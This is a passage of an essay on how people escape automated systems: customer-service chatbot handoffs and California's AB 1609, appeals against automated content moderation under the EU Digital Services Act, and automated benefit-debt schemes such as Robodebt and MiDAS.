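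The AI agent started 11,069 chats, and a human took over in 65% of them. Wang and colleagues compared each chat with a similar one that a human had handled from the start.

| What happened | Chats | Length | Came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
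| Monitoring software detected frustration or doubt | 954 | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| The worker stepped in before the software did | 1,362 | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| No human took over | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

When the AI agent reached the limits of its abilities, a human could rescue the chat, though this took some extra time. The rescue mostly failed when the software waited for signs of frustration before bringing in a human. These takeovers tended to come later in the chat than the others, after the customer's mood had soured. The workers also seemed to try less hard. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 in the other cases, and were less likely to look for information or suggest solutions, though they showed about as much empathy as usual. Wang and colleagues suspect that the workers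 thought these chats were beyond saving.

The experiment doesn't prove that explanation, though it is plausible. The researchers randomly assigned workers to the AI agent, but they didn't randomize which customers became angry. They matched chats on 12 characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker, but an angry customer's match may have been calm. Some of the angry customers would probably have given a human a low rating too. Alibaba also paid workers by volume for these chats, without the quality bonus it paid on other chats, so they had little reason to spend time on a difficult one.

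The AI agent dates from 2024, and current models can do far more, so a human would probably have to take over fewer chats today. But a better model won't necessarily make employees more willing to help a customer who arrives furious.

The last row of the table shows why low ratings may not identify people who are stuck. Customers who dealt only with the AI agent rated it much lower, but they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Many of them probably got what they needed and still disliked the experience.

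None of the takeover categories covers customers who ask for a human. Customers will often ask before they show the anger that monitoring software is meant to detect, so a chatbot that acts on these requests should produce more of the early takeovers that went well.

### California's 15-minute rule

PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that a California law will give customers a way out of chatbot loops from 1 January 2027. The law, AB 1609, covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally when they deal with customers whose account address is in California, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026).

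These businesses may not pass off a chatbot as a human. During regular business hours, they must provide a simple way to ask for a person, through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give her a specific appointment within one business day. Once she has reached a person, they must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour.

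AB 1609 removes much of the customer's burden of exit. She still has to start the process, but she doesn't have to guess an unusual phrase or give a reason, and the law limits how long she should wait. It doesn't protect her from losses while she waits. If her card payment is due at midnight, the bank can comply by offering her an appointment the next morning and still charge her a late fee.

A business meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so one customer's 40-minute wait isn't necessarily a violation. Customers can't sue under the law, but public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. For the smallest business covered, $10,000 is 0.002% of annual revenue. The law's deterrent effect therefore depends heavily on whether each customer left waiting counts as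 a separate violation, which the law doesn't specify.

There are many exemptions, including for credit reporting agencies, hospitals when dealing with care or billing, and telephone and water services that comply with existing state rules. Emails, web forms and voicemails don't start the 15-minute clock, and an outage or an emergency excuses a delay. The definition of "services" also leaves out those with a free option and a chance to pay later. This could exempt only the free version of an app or, if read broadly, the whole app, including for people who pay.

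### Objections to the law

As introduced in January 2026, the bill required a human within five minutes, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), the legislator who wrote it. Reason Foundation objected in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that this limit and a ten-minute cap on total hold time were too rigid, and that the bill had gaps in enforcement. Legislators largely accepted the first point by extending both limits and adding the appointment option. Enforcement, if anything, became weaker, because an early draft in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) required businesses to run a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach a person, and the final law does not.

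The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) argued in April that employees under time pressure would give worse answers to complex questions. This is a serious objection to any rule about speed. The final law limits only the time a customer spends waiting, so an employee can talk to her for as long as necessary. But an employee who needs to put her on hold to look something up might still hurry.

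In a May 2026 letter, CalChamber argued that time limits were unnecessary because businesses have no incentive to keep people on hold longer than they need to, but Dukes and Zhu have modeled such an incentive. CalChamber also asked how the state's attorney general would measure a "good faith effort". That question is harder to answer, since the final law defines the term without explaining how to measure it. A careful business would record when each customer asked for a person and when they reached one, because it may need to show that its system normally works.

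By June, CalChamber was asking whether any live representative would satisfy the rule, or only one who could resolve the problem. The final law defines a customer service agent as a person who provides customer service or support, without mentioning any power to resolve problems. The law's biggest weakness is that an employee who can only read the transaction record aloud seems to be enough.

Software companies objected instead to how broadly the rules would apply. InternetWorks, an industry group whose letter the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, opposed applying one set of rules to free apps, paid subscriptions and business tools. The Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed covering services that businesses sell to each other. The exemptions for free services and for lines used only between businesses address much of these objections.

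The bill's sponsor was a district of the Communications Workers of America, a union that stands to gain if firms keep more human agents. The committee wrote in its analysis that chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them", but its evidence is thin. It quotes one company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. That is a good reason to offer people a choice, but it is little evidence of how many of them the assistant could have helped.

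### How other laws divide the burden

AB 1609 doesn't make the customer show that the chatbot has failed. Other laws vary on this point.

| Law | Who must comply | What the customer must show to get a human |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1609, California | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | Nothing |
| AB 578, California | Food delivery platforms | That the automated system can't deal with her problem |
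| Customer service law, Spain | Large companies and providers of basic services | Nothing |
| Directive 2023/2673, EU | Firms selling financial services at a distance through online tools | Nothing before she signs a contract; afterwards, that her case is justified |

AB 578, which has applied since January 2026, is closest to a user-justifies design. A customer whose dinner hasn't arrived can reach a person once the automated system has been unable to help. How easily she can do so depends largely on who decides that the system has failed. If the chatbot decides, it can treat a $5 credit as a solution and keep her in the automated loop.

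Spain's law, adopted in December 2025, gave companies a year to adapt. It prohibits them from relying on automated service alone and lets customers ask for a person. Companies must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average, which is much stricter than California's 15 minutes. A percentage target allows for busy days, and inspectors can check it from call records more easily than they can judge a company's good faith. The target doesn't ensure that the person who answers can help.

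The EU directive has applied since June 2026. Someone considering a loan online can ask for a human to explain it, and she doesn't have to give a reason. After she signs, she has this right only "in justified cases". This makes some sense, because an explanation is most useful while she can still decline the loan. But many of the most important problems, such as a missed payment or a charge she doesn't understand, arise later, when she has to justify her request.

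The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a wider consumer law on manipulative design. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and member governments would then have to approve the law, so companies do not have to comply yet.

### Designing the handoff

AB 1609 sets a deadline for reaching a person but leaves the business to decide how the handoff works. The design below covers the handoff from the customer's first sign that she wants to leave the chatbot until an employee closes her case.

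1. Recognise the request. The chatbot should accept "agent", "human", a repeated zero and "this is useless", in every language it supports. If it isn't sure, it should ask once whether she wants a person and show a button for yes. It should also offer a person after two failed attempts to understand her, or as soon as it knows that it lacks the power to do what she wants. At Alibaba, takeovers for that second reason went best.

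2. Recognise the problem separately. "I didn't buy this" should open a dispute whether or not she asks for a human. Otherwise she could lose rights because she was too busy trying to get out of the chat to ask for a dispute in so many words.

3. Make at most one offer of help, and only if the chatbot is above the threshold for this type of case. The offer must be specific, such as "I can open a dispute for the $150 now, or connect you to a person", and both options should be equally easy to choose. If she asks again or ignores the offer, the handoff goes ahead. The limit applies to the whole case, so closing the chat and starting another shouldn't earn her a second offer.

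4. Tell her how long the wait will be and let her choose between the queue and a callback. If the chatbot has already failed, the time she spent with it should count towards her place in line. Kagan and colleagues found that a shorter wait after a failure makes people more willing to try a chatbot in the first place. The bank shouldn't extend this to everyone who opens the chat, or customers will learn to type one message just to jump the queue. She can pass the identity check while she waits.

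5. Send the history with her. The employee needs her own words as well as a summary, because a summary can omit the one detail that matters. She should see the summary first and be able to correct it.

6. Give the case to someone who can act on it or pass it directly to a colleague who can. The bank should also judge employees on how well they handle transferred cases. If it pays them only by the number they finish, the angriest customers will probably get the least effort.

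For the bank's customer, the summary might read:

> The customer disputes a $150 charge from a shop she says she has never used. She wants the charge removed and has asked for a person. The chatbot showed her the transaction record three times and did not open a dispute. A card payment is due at midnight. Her identity was checked at 11.24 p.m.

An employee who reads this can begin with "I can see you didn't make this purchase, so let me open a dispute", and the customer doesn't have to type the amount again.

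The last problem is that there may be no employee to read the summary at 11.24 p.m. AB 1609 requires a way to reach a person only during regular business hours, so the bank could legally provide none at that hour, but it should still accept the request. The chatbot can open the dispute, block the card if she agrees, and pause the payment deadline, and the bank can undo all three later if she is mistaken. The chatbot should then give her a reference number and let her choose a time for an employee to call the next working day.

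If a thief is using a customer's card on a Friday night, a reply on Monday is too late. A bank that takes payments at all hours needs someone on call for cases in which money is leaving an account. It doesn't need a full night shift, because the chatbot can ask the customer whether that is happening and wake the employee only if the answer is yes.

If she misses Monday's call, the employee should send her a message and call again at another time. The dispute should stay open in the meantime, and the chatbot should not be able to close it for lack of a reply.

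## Handling appeals against automated content moderation

Someone whose account a platform has closed wants the decision changed, whereas a customer who can't get past a chatbot usually wants to reach a person. The account holder may also be losing income while working out how to contest the decision.

In March 2026 Meta notified Camille Hanson that it had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, saying she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She and her husband used the accounts, which had nearly a million followers, to run an English-teaching business from Portugal. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, telling her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the refusal as automated.

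That message was misleading for someone in Portugal, because EU law lets her take the decision to an outside body, and she can also go to court.

### What EU law transfers to the platform

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets platforms use software to remove posts and close accounts, but makes them do some of the work when a user objects.

Article 17 requires the platform to send a statement of reasons that identifies the rule, the facts behind the decision, any use of automation and the ways to contest it. "Fraud and deception" identifies a rule but gives no facts. Meta did not point to a particular post, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Without one, Hanson could only deny being a fraudster, which did not distinguish her from an actual fraudster.

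Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. Having an employee read each complaint clearly satisfies this rule, but a platform might argue that having an employee watch a dashboard while software rejects thousands of complaints does too. Husovec (2024) argues in *Fair Moderation Process* that the platform must at least respond properly to the user's objections, which would rule out a form letter.

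Under Article 21, she can go to an out-of-court settlement body, a private organisation that a national regulator has certified. She doesn't have to complain to the platform first, as the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* explains. The body mostly judges the case by the platform's own rules, so it can find that Meta misapplied its fraud policy but can't rewrite the policy.

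Users pay little or nothing to appeal. If the user wins, the platform pays all the fees, and a user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. Husovec, who helped develop the idea, wanted every mistake to cost the platform a little, to give it a reason to make fewer.

An appeal fee penalizes a platform's mistakes only if losing costs the platform more than winning. Suppose a body charges the user €20 and the platform €200. The platform pays €200 if it was right and €220 if it was wrong, because it must also refund the user's fee, so the mistake itself costs €20. Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026) takes disputes about six social media platforms and charges users nothing. It is funded by a fee that platforms pay for each case, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, so a platform may pay about the same whether it wins or loses.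 A platform can still save money by reducing the number of disputes, either by making better decisions or by not telling users that the Centre exists. The Centre complains that platforms have made no progress on telling users.

The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, which only has to engage with the process in good faith. Husovec calls such decisions "systemically but not individually binding", meaning that a platform may reject any one of them but can't routinely ignore them without justification. Other scholars think good faith only requires the platform to take part. Platforms' behaviour has been closer to this second reading. The Centre reviewed over 1,000 disputes from three civil society groups about posts that platforms had left up, and agreed with the groups in 68% of them. It knows of only a handful of cases in which a platform then acted.

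| Step | Who starts it | Who gives reasons | How long it takes | Who bears the loss meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform closes the account (Article 17) | Platform | Platform | Immediate | Account holder |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | Account holder | She explains the mistake, and the platform must give reasons for its answer | No fixed deadline | Account holder |
| Settlement body (Article 21) | Account holder | She explains the dispute, and the platform should supply the content | 65 days on average at Appeals Centre Europe | Account holder |
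| Court | Account holder | Depends on national law | Varies by country | Account holder, unless the court orders otherwise |

The Act shifts much of the work of giving reasons, and most of the fees, to the platform. The user still has to start every appeal and bear the loss until someone decides it.

### How often appeals succeed

Far more people appeal to the platform than to anybody else. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports, using European Commission figures, that by February 2026 users in the EU had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them, nearly 50 million. The total doesn't separate automated decisions from human ones, so it can't be used to determine which kind is more often wrong. The 30% also isn't the platforms' error rate, because users choose which decisions to contest.

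Appeals Centre Europe received about 12,400 eligible disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. In some of its decisions, the Centre judged the disputed content, which the platform had supplied. In the rest, it found for the user by default because the platform had sent nothing, usually for 30 days.

| What the user disputed | Decisions after seeing the content | Share that went against the platform | Default decisions for the user |
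|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Platform left up a post the user had reported | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Platform suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

(The last figure comes from subtracting the other defaults from the total of 7,378.)

The bottom row matters most to someone like Hanson. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. The Centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but they sometimes reply that they can't find it or send only the user's profile bio.

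Some of this may have an innocent explanation. Platforms closed most of these accounts under their account policies, and such a decision might rest on a pattern of logins or links to other accounts rather than on a single post. But then the platform should send a description of the pattern, because somebody must have had a reason for the suspension.

The default decisions follow the courtroom rule that a party with the burden of producing evidence loses if it produces none. That burden is formally on the platform, but the default in practice still favours it. The Centre, unlike a court, can't enforce the result, so the account can stay closed even after the platform loses the dispute.

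The process can work when a platform cooperates. In March 2025, a Romanian user disputed TikTok's decision to suspend their account for hate speech. The Centre received the post in May, found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the penalty. TikTok told the Centre that it had done so.

### The suspensions of 2025 and 2026

Hanson lost her accounts after tens of thousands of people complained in 2025 that Meta had banned them by mistake, many of them over alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC, whose *Angry, confused and worried about police* tells some of their stories. Meta admitted a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one.

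Meta suspended a 21-year-old in Texas, who hopes to work as a lawyer in juvenile justice, under its child exploitation policy without identifying a post. She wondered whether software had mistaken her and a friend of the same age, both in bikini tops, for children. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised it with the press office. A Dutch woman who had spent five years building an account for her dress shop got it back the week the BBC asked about her, but Instagram suspended her personal account five minutes later.

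Meta could review a ban in hours, but the quick way to get a review was through a journalist. Cases that reach the press are a poor sample, and a company may restore an account to avoid bad publicity even if the ban was right, so we can't use them to estimate how many bans were mistaken. But they suggest that a shortage of reviewing time wasn't the only reason people waited for weeks.

Users also complained that AI handled their appeals and that they could only speak to a person by paying for a Meta Verified subscription. Meta didn't comment on this to the BBC. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the body Meta set up to review its moderation, describes similar complaints among more than 750 public comments. Banned users have no account to subscribe with, so some created new ones just to pay for support. Some got no useful help, and some lost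 the new account too, because Meta prohibits banned users from opening another.

Selling support gives a platform a bad incentive, even if nobody there intends to exploit it, because the subscription is worth more when the free appeal process is worse. A platform can reasonably charge for faster help with advertising or settings, but it shouldn't charge users to have it check whether a moderation decision was a mistake.

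Human review doesn't guarantee that an appeal will correct a mistaken ban. A former teacher from London spent a month appealing against an Instagram ban for child exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case and confirmed the ban. Instagram restored the account and apologised at the end of July, but banned him again within hours of the BBC's questions to Meta.

Human review can fail because the reviewer sees only what the software saw. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let people add explanations or evidence to an appeal, the law firm Slaughter and May reports. The Texan couldn't have explained that her friend was 21. Meta has since agreed to provide a text box and let users attach up to three files when they contest a post's removal or demotion, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits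 to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The Commission made the commitments binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to carry them out.

That is a real improvement for posts. In the German report *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) objects that the commitments do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions. InternetUA reports that Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most commonly about restrictions on accounts and services without adequate reasons.

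Settlement bodies don't cover every dispute. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't take cases about child abuse material or hacked accounts, so people who face the most damaging accusation have to find another body or go to court. Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, had both problems. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until The New York Times intervened.

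Meta announced in March 2026 that it would give AI a larger role in moderation. Constantin reports that AI would also handle appeals, while InternetUA reports an assurance that people would keep the final say. Meta later laid off thousands of employees, including some who did this work.

### The platforms' case for limiting appeals

Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It adds that older tools caused the five bans that The New York Times raised with it. If the 13% figure is right, the software wrongly bans 870 people for every 1,000 that human staff would wrongly ban.

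How many wrongly banned users stay banned depends on the appeal. If a reviewer with new evidence reinstates 60% of the 1,000 users whom human staff wrongly banned, 400 stay banned. If software similar to the original moderator reviews the same evidence and reinstates only 20% of the 870 users whom software wrongly banned, 696 stay banned. These reinstatement rates are invented, but a second check is worth little if it tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. Software's greater accuracy is therefore a good reason to let it make the first decision, but a much weaker reason to let it judge the appeal.

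Volume is a more serious objection. If each of the 165 million contested decisions took an employee five minutes, the total would be nearly 14 million hours, or about 4,000 full-time jobs over two years across all the platforms. Large platforms could afford that, but making appeals easier would bring more of them, and many would be hopeless. McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for entirely legitimate reasons.

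Software can lift a ban at once when the user's evidence plainly clears them, since lifting a ban needs less scrutiny than upholding one. A person should read an appeal before the platform refuses it. Appeals that involve long-standing accounts, people's livelihoods or accusations of serious crime should come first, while an appeal from a new account that has sent 5,000 identical messages can wait.

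Spammers and fraudsters will also appeal, and they can automate their appeals. Article 23 of the Act requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. Husovec points out that even a small fee deters some abuse, because only successful users get it back. Free settlement bodies lack this deterrent, but people who couldn't risk the fee can use them.

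Hackers can also exploit an appeals channel to get into accounts. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. Such attacks are a good reason to check a person's identity before returning an account and to keep the power to reverse a ban separate from the power to change a password or email address, but they don't justify refusing to review the ban.

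The strongest case for limits is that posts can hurt people. In the Oversight Board's case, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The journalist had to complain through Meta employees she knew before the company acted on the threats and closed the account. A rule that kept such posts up until the last appeal would be indefensible.

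But she needed an effective appeal as much as any banned user. People who report harmful posts can also use Articles 20 and 21, and Appeals Centre Europe found against platforms in 70% of the hate speech cases in which it reviewed a post they had left up. Harm to third parties is a reason to review quickly and to take some content down in the meantime, but it doesn't justify making review harder to get.

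### Whether the content stays up during the review

The Digital Services Act has no "stay-put" rule like the one in the US school case, so a platform can keep a post or an account down during an appeal. Husovec infers a narrower protection from the duty to reverse mistakes. On that reading, a platform may disable disputed content but not delete it until the time for an internal appeal runs out, so a user who wins can get her photos back.

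A designer can do better by comparing two harms. Let *q* be the chance that the content breaks the rules. Let *U* be the daily harm if it does and stays up, and *D* the daily harm if it doesn't and stays down. Taking it down costs less when

*q* × *U* > (1 − *q*) × *D*, which is the same as *q* > *D*/(*D* + *U*).

If wrongly leaving content up during a review does as much harm as wrongly taking it down, the content should come down when it is more likely than not to break the rules. If wrongly leaving it up does nine times as much harm, it should come down when the chance that it breaks the rules is above 10%. The length of the review doesn't affect this threshold as long as both harms grow steadily, but a review that takes twice as long does twice the damage to whoever is harmed by a wrong choice.

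| Content | Main consideration | Status during review |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Almost always a correct call, and little is lost if an honest message waits | Down |
| Satire | Software easily mistakes it for what it mocks, and a topical joke soon loses its value | Up, but without recommending it to new people |
| Suspected child abuse material | Each copy that spreads does harm that nobody can undo | Down at once, with an urgent human check |
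| A trader's account | A mistaken closure costs income every day, but a fraudulent shop costs its customers money | Partly open |

Spam is the easiest case. The Digital Services Act doesn't require a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. This is sensible because an explanation would help the sender evade the filter. Such content does real harm. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) described millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, with billions of views in the EU. If the filter catches an honest trader, she can still appeal, but her advertisement should stay down until someone has checked it.

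Satire calls for the opposite default. A joke about a candidate is worth little if it reappears 65 days later, after the election. Withholding the post from recommendations limits its spread if the software was right, but it also shrinks the satirist's audience, and under the Act it is a restriction she can contest. The default shouldn't cover a credible threat against a real person. The Oversight Board accepts that some violent language is figurative, but found that the bullseyes were not.

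A platform should block a suspected child abuse image without waiting for certainty, but decide separately what to do with the rest of the account. If the image matches one that investigators have already identified, closing the whole account is reasonable. If software has only guessed that someone in the image is underage, the platform can block the image and stop the account from posting while a trained person checks, preferably the same day. Until then, its messages to the user should be neutral, because restoring the account doesn't undo the harm of an automated accusation of child exploitation. People also need a way to download their other photos and messages.

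While a trader's appeal is pending, the platform's options shouldn't be limited to closing the shop or leaving it open. Suppose an honest shop loses €200 a day if it is closed, and a fraudulent one takes €300 a day from buyers if it stays open. If the platform instead left the page visible but held all payments until it decided, an honest shop would lose perhaps €80 a day because impatient customers would leave, and a fraudulent one could still cost buyers €30 a day by persuading some of them to pay outside the platform.

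| Chance the shop is fraudulent | Average daily loss if it stays open | If the platform holds payments | If the platform closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €30 | €75 | €180 |
| 40% | €120 | €60 | €120 |
| 90% | €270 | €35 | €20 |

With these figures, holding payments is the cheapest choice whenever the chance of fraud is between 23% and 80%, which covers most of the cases that would need careful review.

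According to the Oversight Board, Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, and the next step is a permanent ban. The Board suggests a read-only mode, in which the user keeps her account but can't post for a fixed period. Hanson's followers could then have found her old lessons and a way to contact her while Meta looked into the accusation.

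A partial restriction also needs a deadline, or the platform can keep a trader's account restricted for months. If no qualified person has confirmed the decision within, say, three working days, the account should reopen fully, unless the platform can state a specific danger to other people. The same should happen if a settlement body asks for the evidence behind a suspension and the platform sends nothing for 30 days. Platforms could adopt that rule now, without waiting for settlement decisions to become binding.

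## Designing benefits systems so that claimants need not disprove the machine

Someone who claims unemployment benefit has only one agency to claim it from, whereas a customer who gives up on a bank's chatbot can change banks and a trader who gives up on Instagram can sell elsewhere. If the agency's software finds that the claimant earned too much, the exit she wants is a review of that finding. If she gives up, the finding stands, and she may lose the income she lives on or owe a debt that the agency can take from her next tax refund.

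Herd and Moynihan's 2018 book *Administrative Burden* describes three burdens of dealing with the state. People have to learn what a program offers and requires, comply with its forms and deadlines, and put up with the stigma and stress. Herd and Moynihan argue that governments often impose these burdens deliberately, because making a program harder to use shrinks it without a vote to cut it. Automation can reduce all three burdens if an agency answers its questions from its own records, but it also lets an agency impose them on hundreds of thousands of people at once.

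### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australia pays unemployment benefit fortnightly, and recipients report their earnings each fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began the scheme later known as Robodebt, which compared those reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match, the department asked recipients to explain. If they didn't supply their earnings for each fortnight, the software spread their annual income evenly across the fortnights and recalculated their benefit. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, noticed this in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

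Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit shrinks, then loses 50 cents of it for each extra dollar. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average.

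| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The claimant reported everything correctly, and the tax office's figure is correct too, but the average isn't evidence of what she earned in any particular fortnight. Averaging works for someone whose earnings hardly changed all year, but people usually claim unemployment benefit because their earnings have changed.

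Recipients needed payslips to clear a Robodebt debt. The scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed a payslip from a café that had closed years earlier. The department could demand payroll records from employers, and its staff had often done so before Robodebt, but under the scheme it left that work to recipients. They had the burden of production, although an employer or the department could find the records more easily. They also had the burden of persuasion, because the department's estimate from averaged income stood if they found nothing.

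Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

Some recipients got out while the scheme was still running. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases during that time. But each decision applied only to the person who had appealed. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department didn't challenge them at a higher level, where the rulings would have been published, so other recipients had little chance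 of learning that the argument worked.

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, published in July 2023, found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and didn't comply with the law on calculating income. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

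On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second robodebt class action settlement. It provides A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million that recipients received in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people registered for the new money, an average of A$3,800 each. Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, although the scheme began as a way to save money.

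### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake but also accused people of fraud. From October 2013 its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), compared claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in January and February, lost her job on 1 March and claimed benefits. Spread over the 13 weeks of the quarter, her wages come to $400 a week, so she appears to have worked throughout March.

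MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. It didn't explain why the agency suspected her. She had ten days to reply, and the questionnaire often went to an online account she had no reason to check after she stopped claiming. If she didn't reply, the software could find that she had committed fraud without anyone at the agency reviewing her case. State law added a penalty of four times the overpayment, so $1,000 in disputed benefits became a $5,000 debt.

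The agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and staff later reviewed many of the old findings.

| Fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decided alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Software identified the case and staff had some involvement (as of May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 48% |
| Person didn't appeal (completed review, August 2017) | Over 62,000 | About 44,000 | 70% |

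The first row's figures come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the second row's from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the third row's from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The last row probably includes many of the cases in the first two.

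The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS as a whole covers only the fully automated findings that the state had reviewed by then (Associated Press, 2017). The 48% figure is in some ways more worrying, because staff had handled those cases and the agency still reversed nearly half. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wage information. An employee who checks a claim against the same average will often repeat the software's mistake.

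Nobody in the last row had appealed. An agency that judged its software by the number of successful appeals would have counted all 62,000 findings as correct.

MiDAS also treated silence as evidence of guilt, which makes sense only if guilty people are much more likely to stay silent than innocent ones. Suppose the software flags 1,000 people, 100 of whom have committed fraud. Of those 100, 80 ignore the questionnaire, and so do 540 of the 900 honest people, mostly because they never see it. The chance that a silent person has committed fraud is then 80/620, or 13%, which is barely higher than the 10% for everyone flagged.

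The University of Michigan's science and technology policy program (STPP, 2024) reports that about 40,000 people faced false accusations and that some waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### What happens to a Medicaid patient who does nothing

States run Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, under federal rules and usually have to check once a year that each person still qualifies. The program uses two opposite defaults, which CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, sets out in its rule *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026).

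| | Renewal from data | Renewal by form |
|---|---|---|
| When the state uses it | Reliable records show that she still qualifies | The records aren't enough |
| What she has to do | Nothing, unless the state has a fact wrong | Sign and return a form within at least 30 days, with any missing information |
| If she does nothing | She stays insured | She loses her insurance, but can send the form within the next 90 days without reapplying |

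Two equally poor women who both ignore their mail can get opposite results if one works for a large employer whose payroll data the state can see and the other cleans houses for cash.

The largest test of these defaults came in 2023 and 2024. During the pandemic, Congress had given states extra money on condition that they kept people enrolled in Medicaid. When that condition ended, states had to check everyone's eligibility. By September 2024 they had renewed coverage for about 56 million people and removed about 25 million, according to KFF, a health research organisation. States used available data to renew more than half of the 56 million. About 69% of the people removed, or 17 million, lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form.

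Not all of the 17 million still qualified. Some had moved to another state or found jobs with insurance, and had no reason to send back the form. But the states removed people without finding out whether they still qualified. People whom states can renew from data also tend to have steadier, better-documented incomes, so the default alone doesn't explain the different results.

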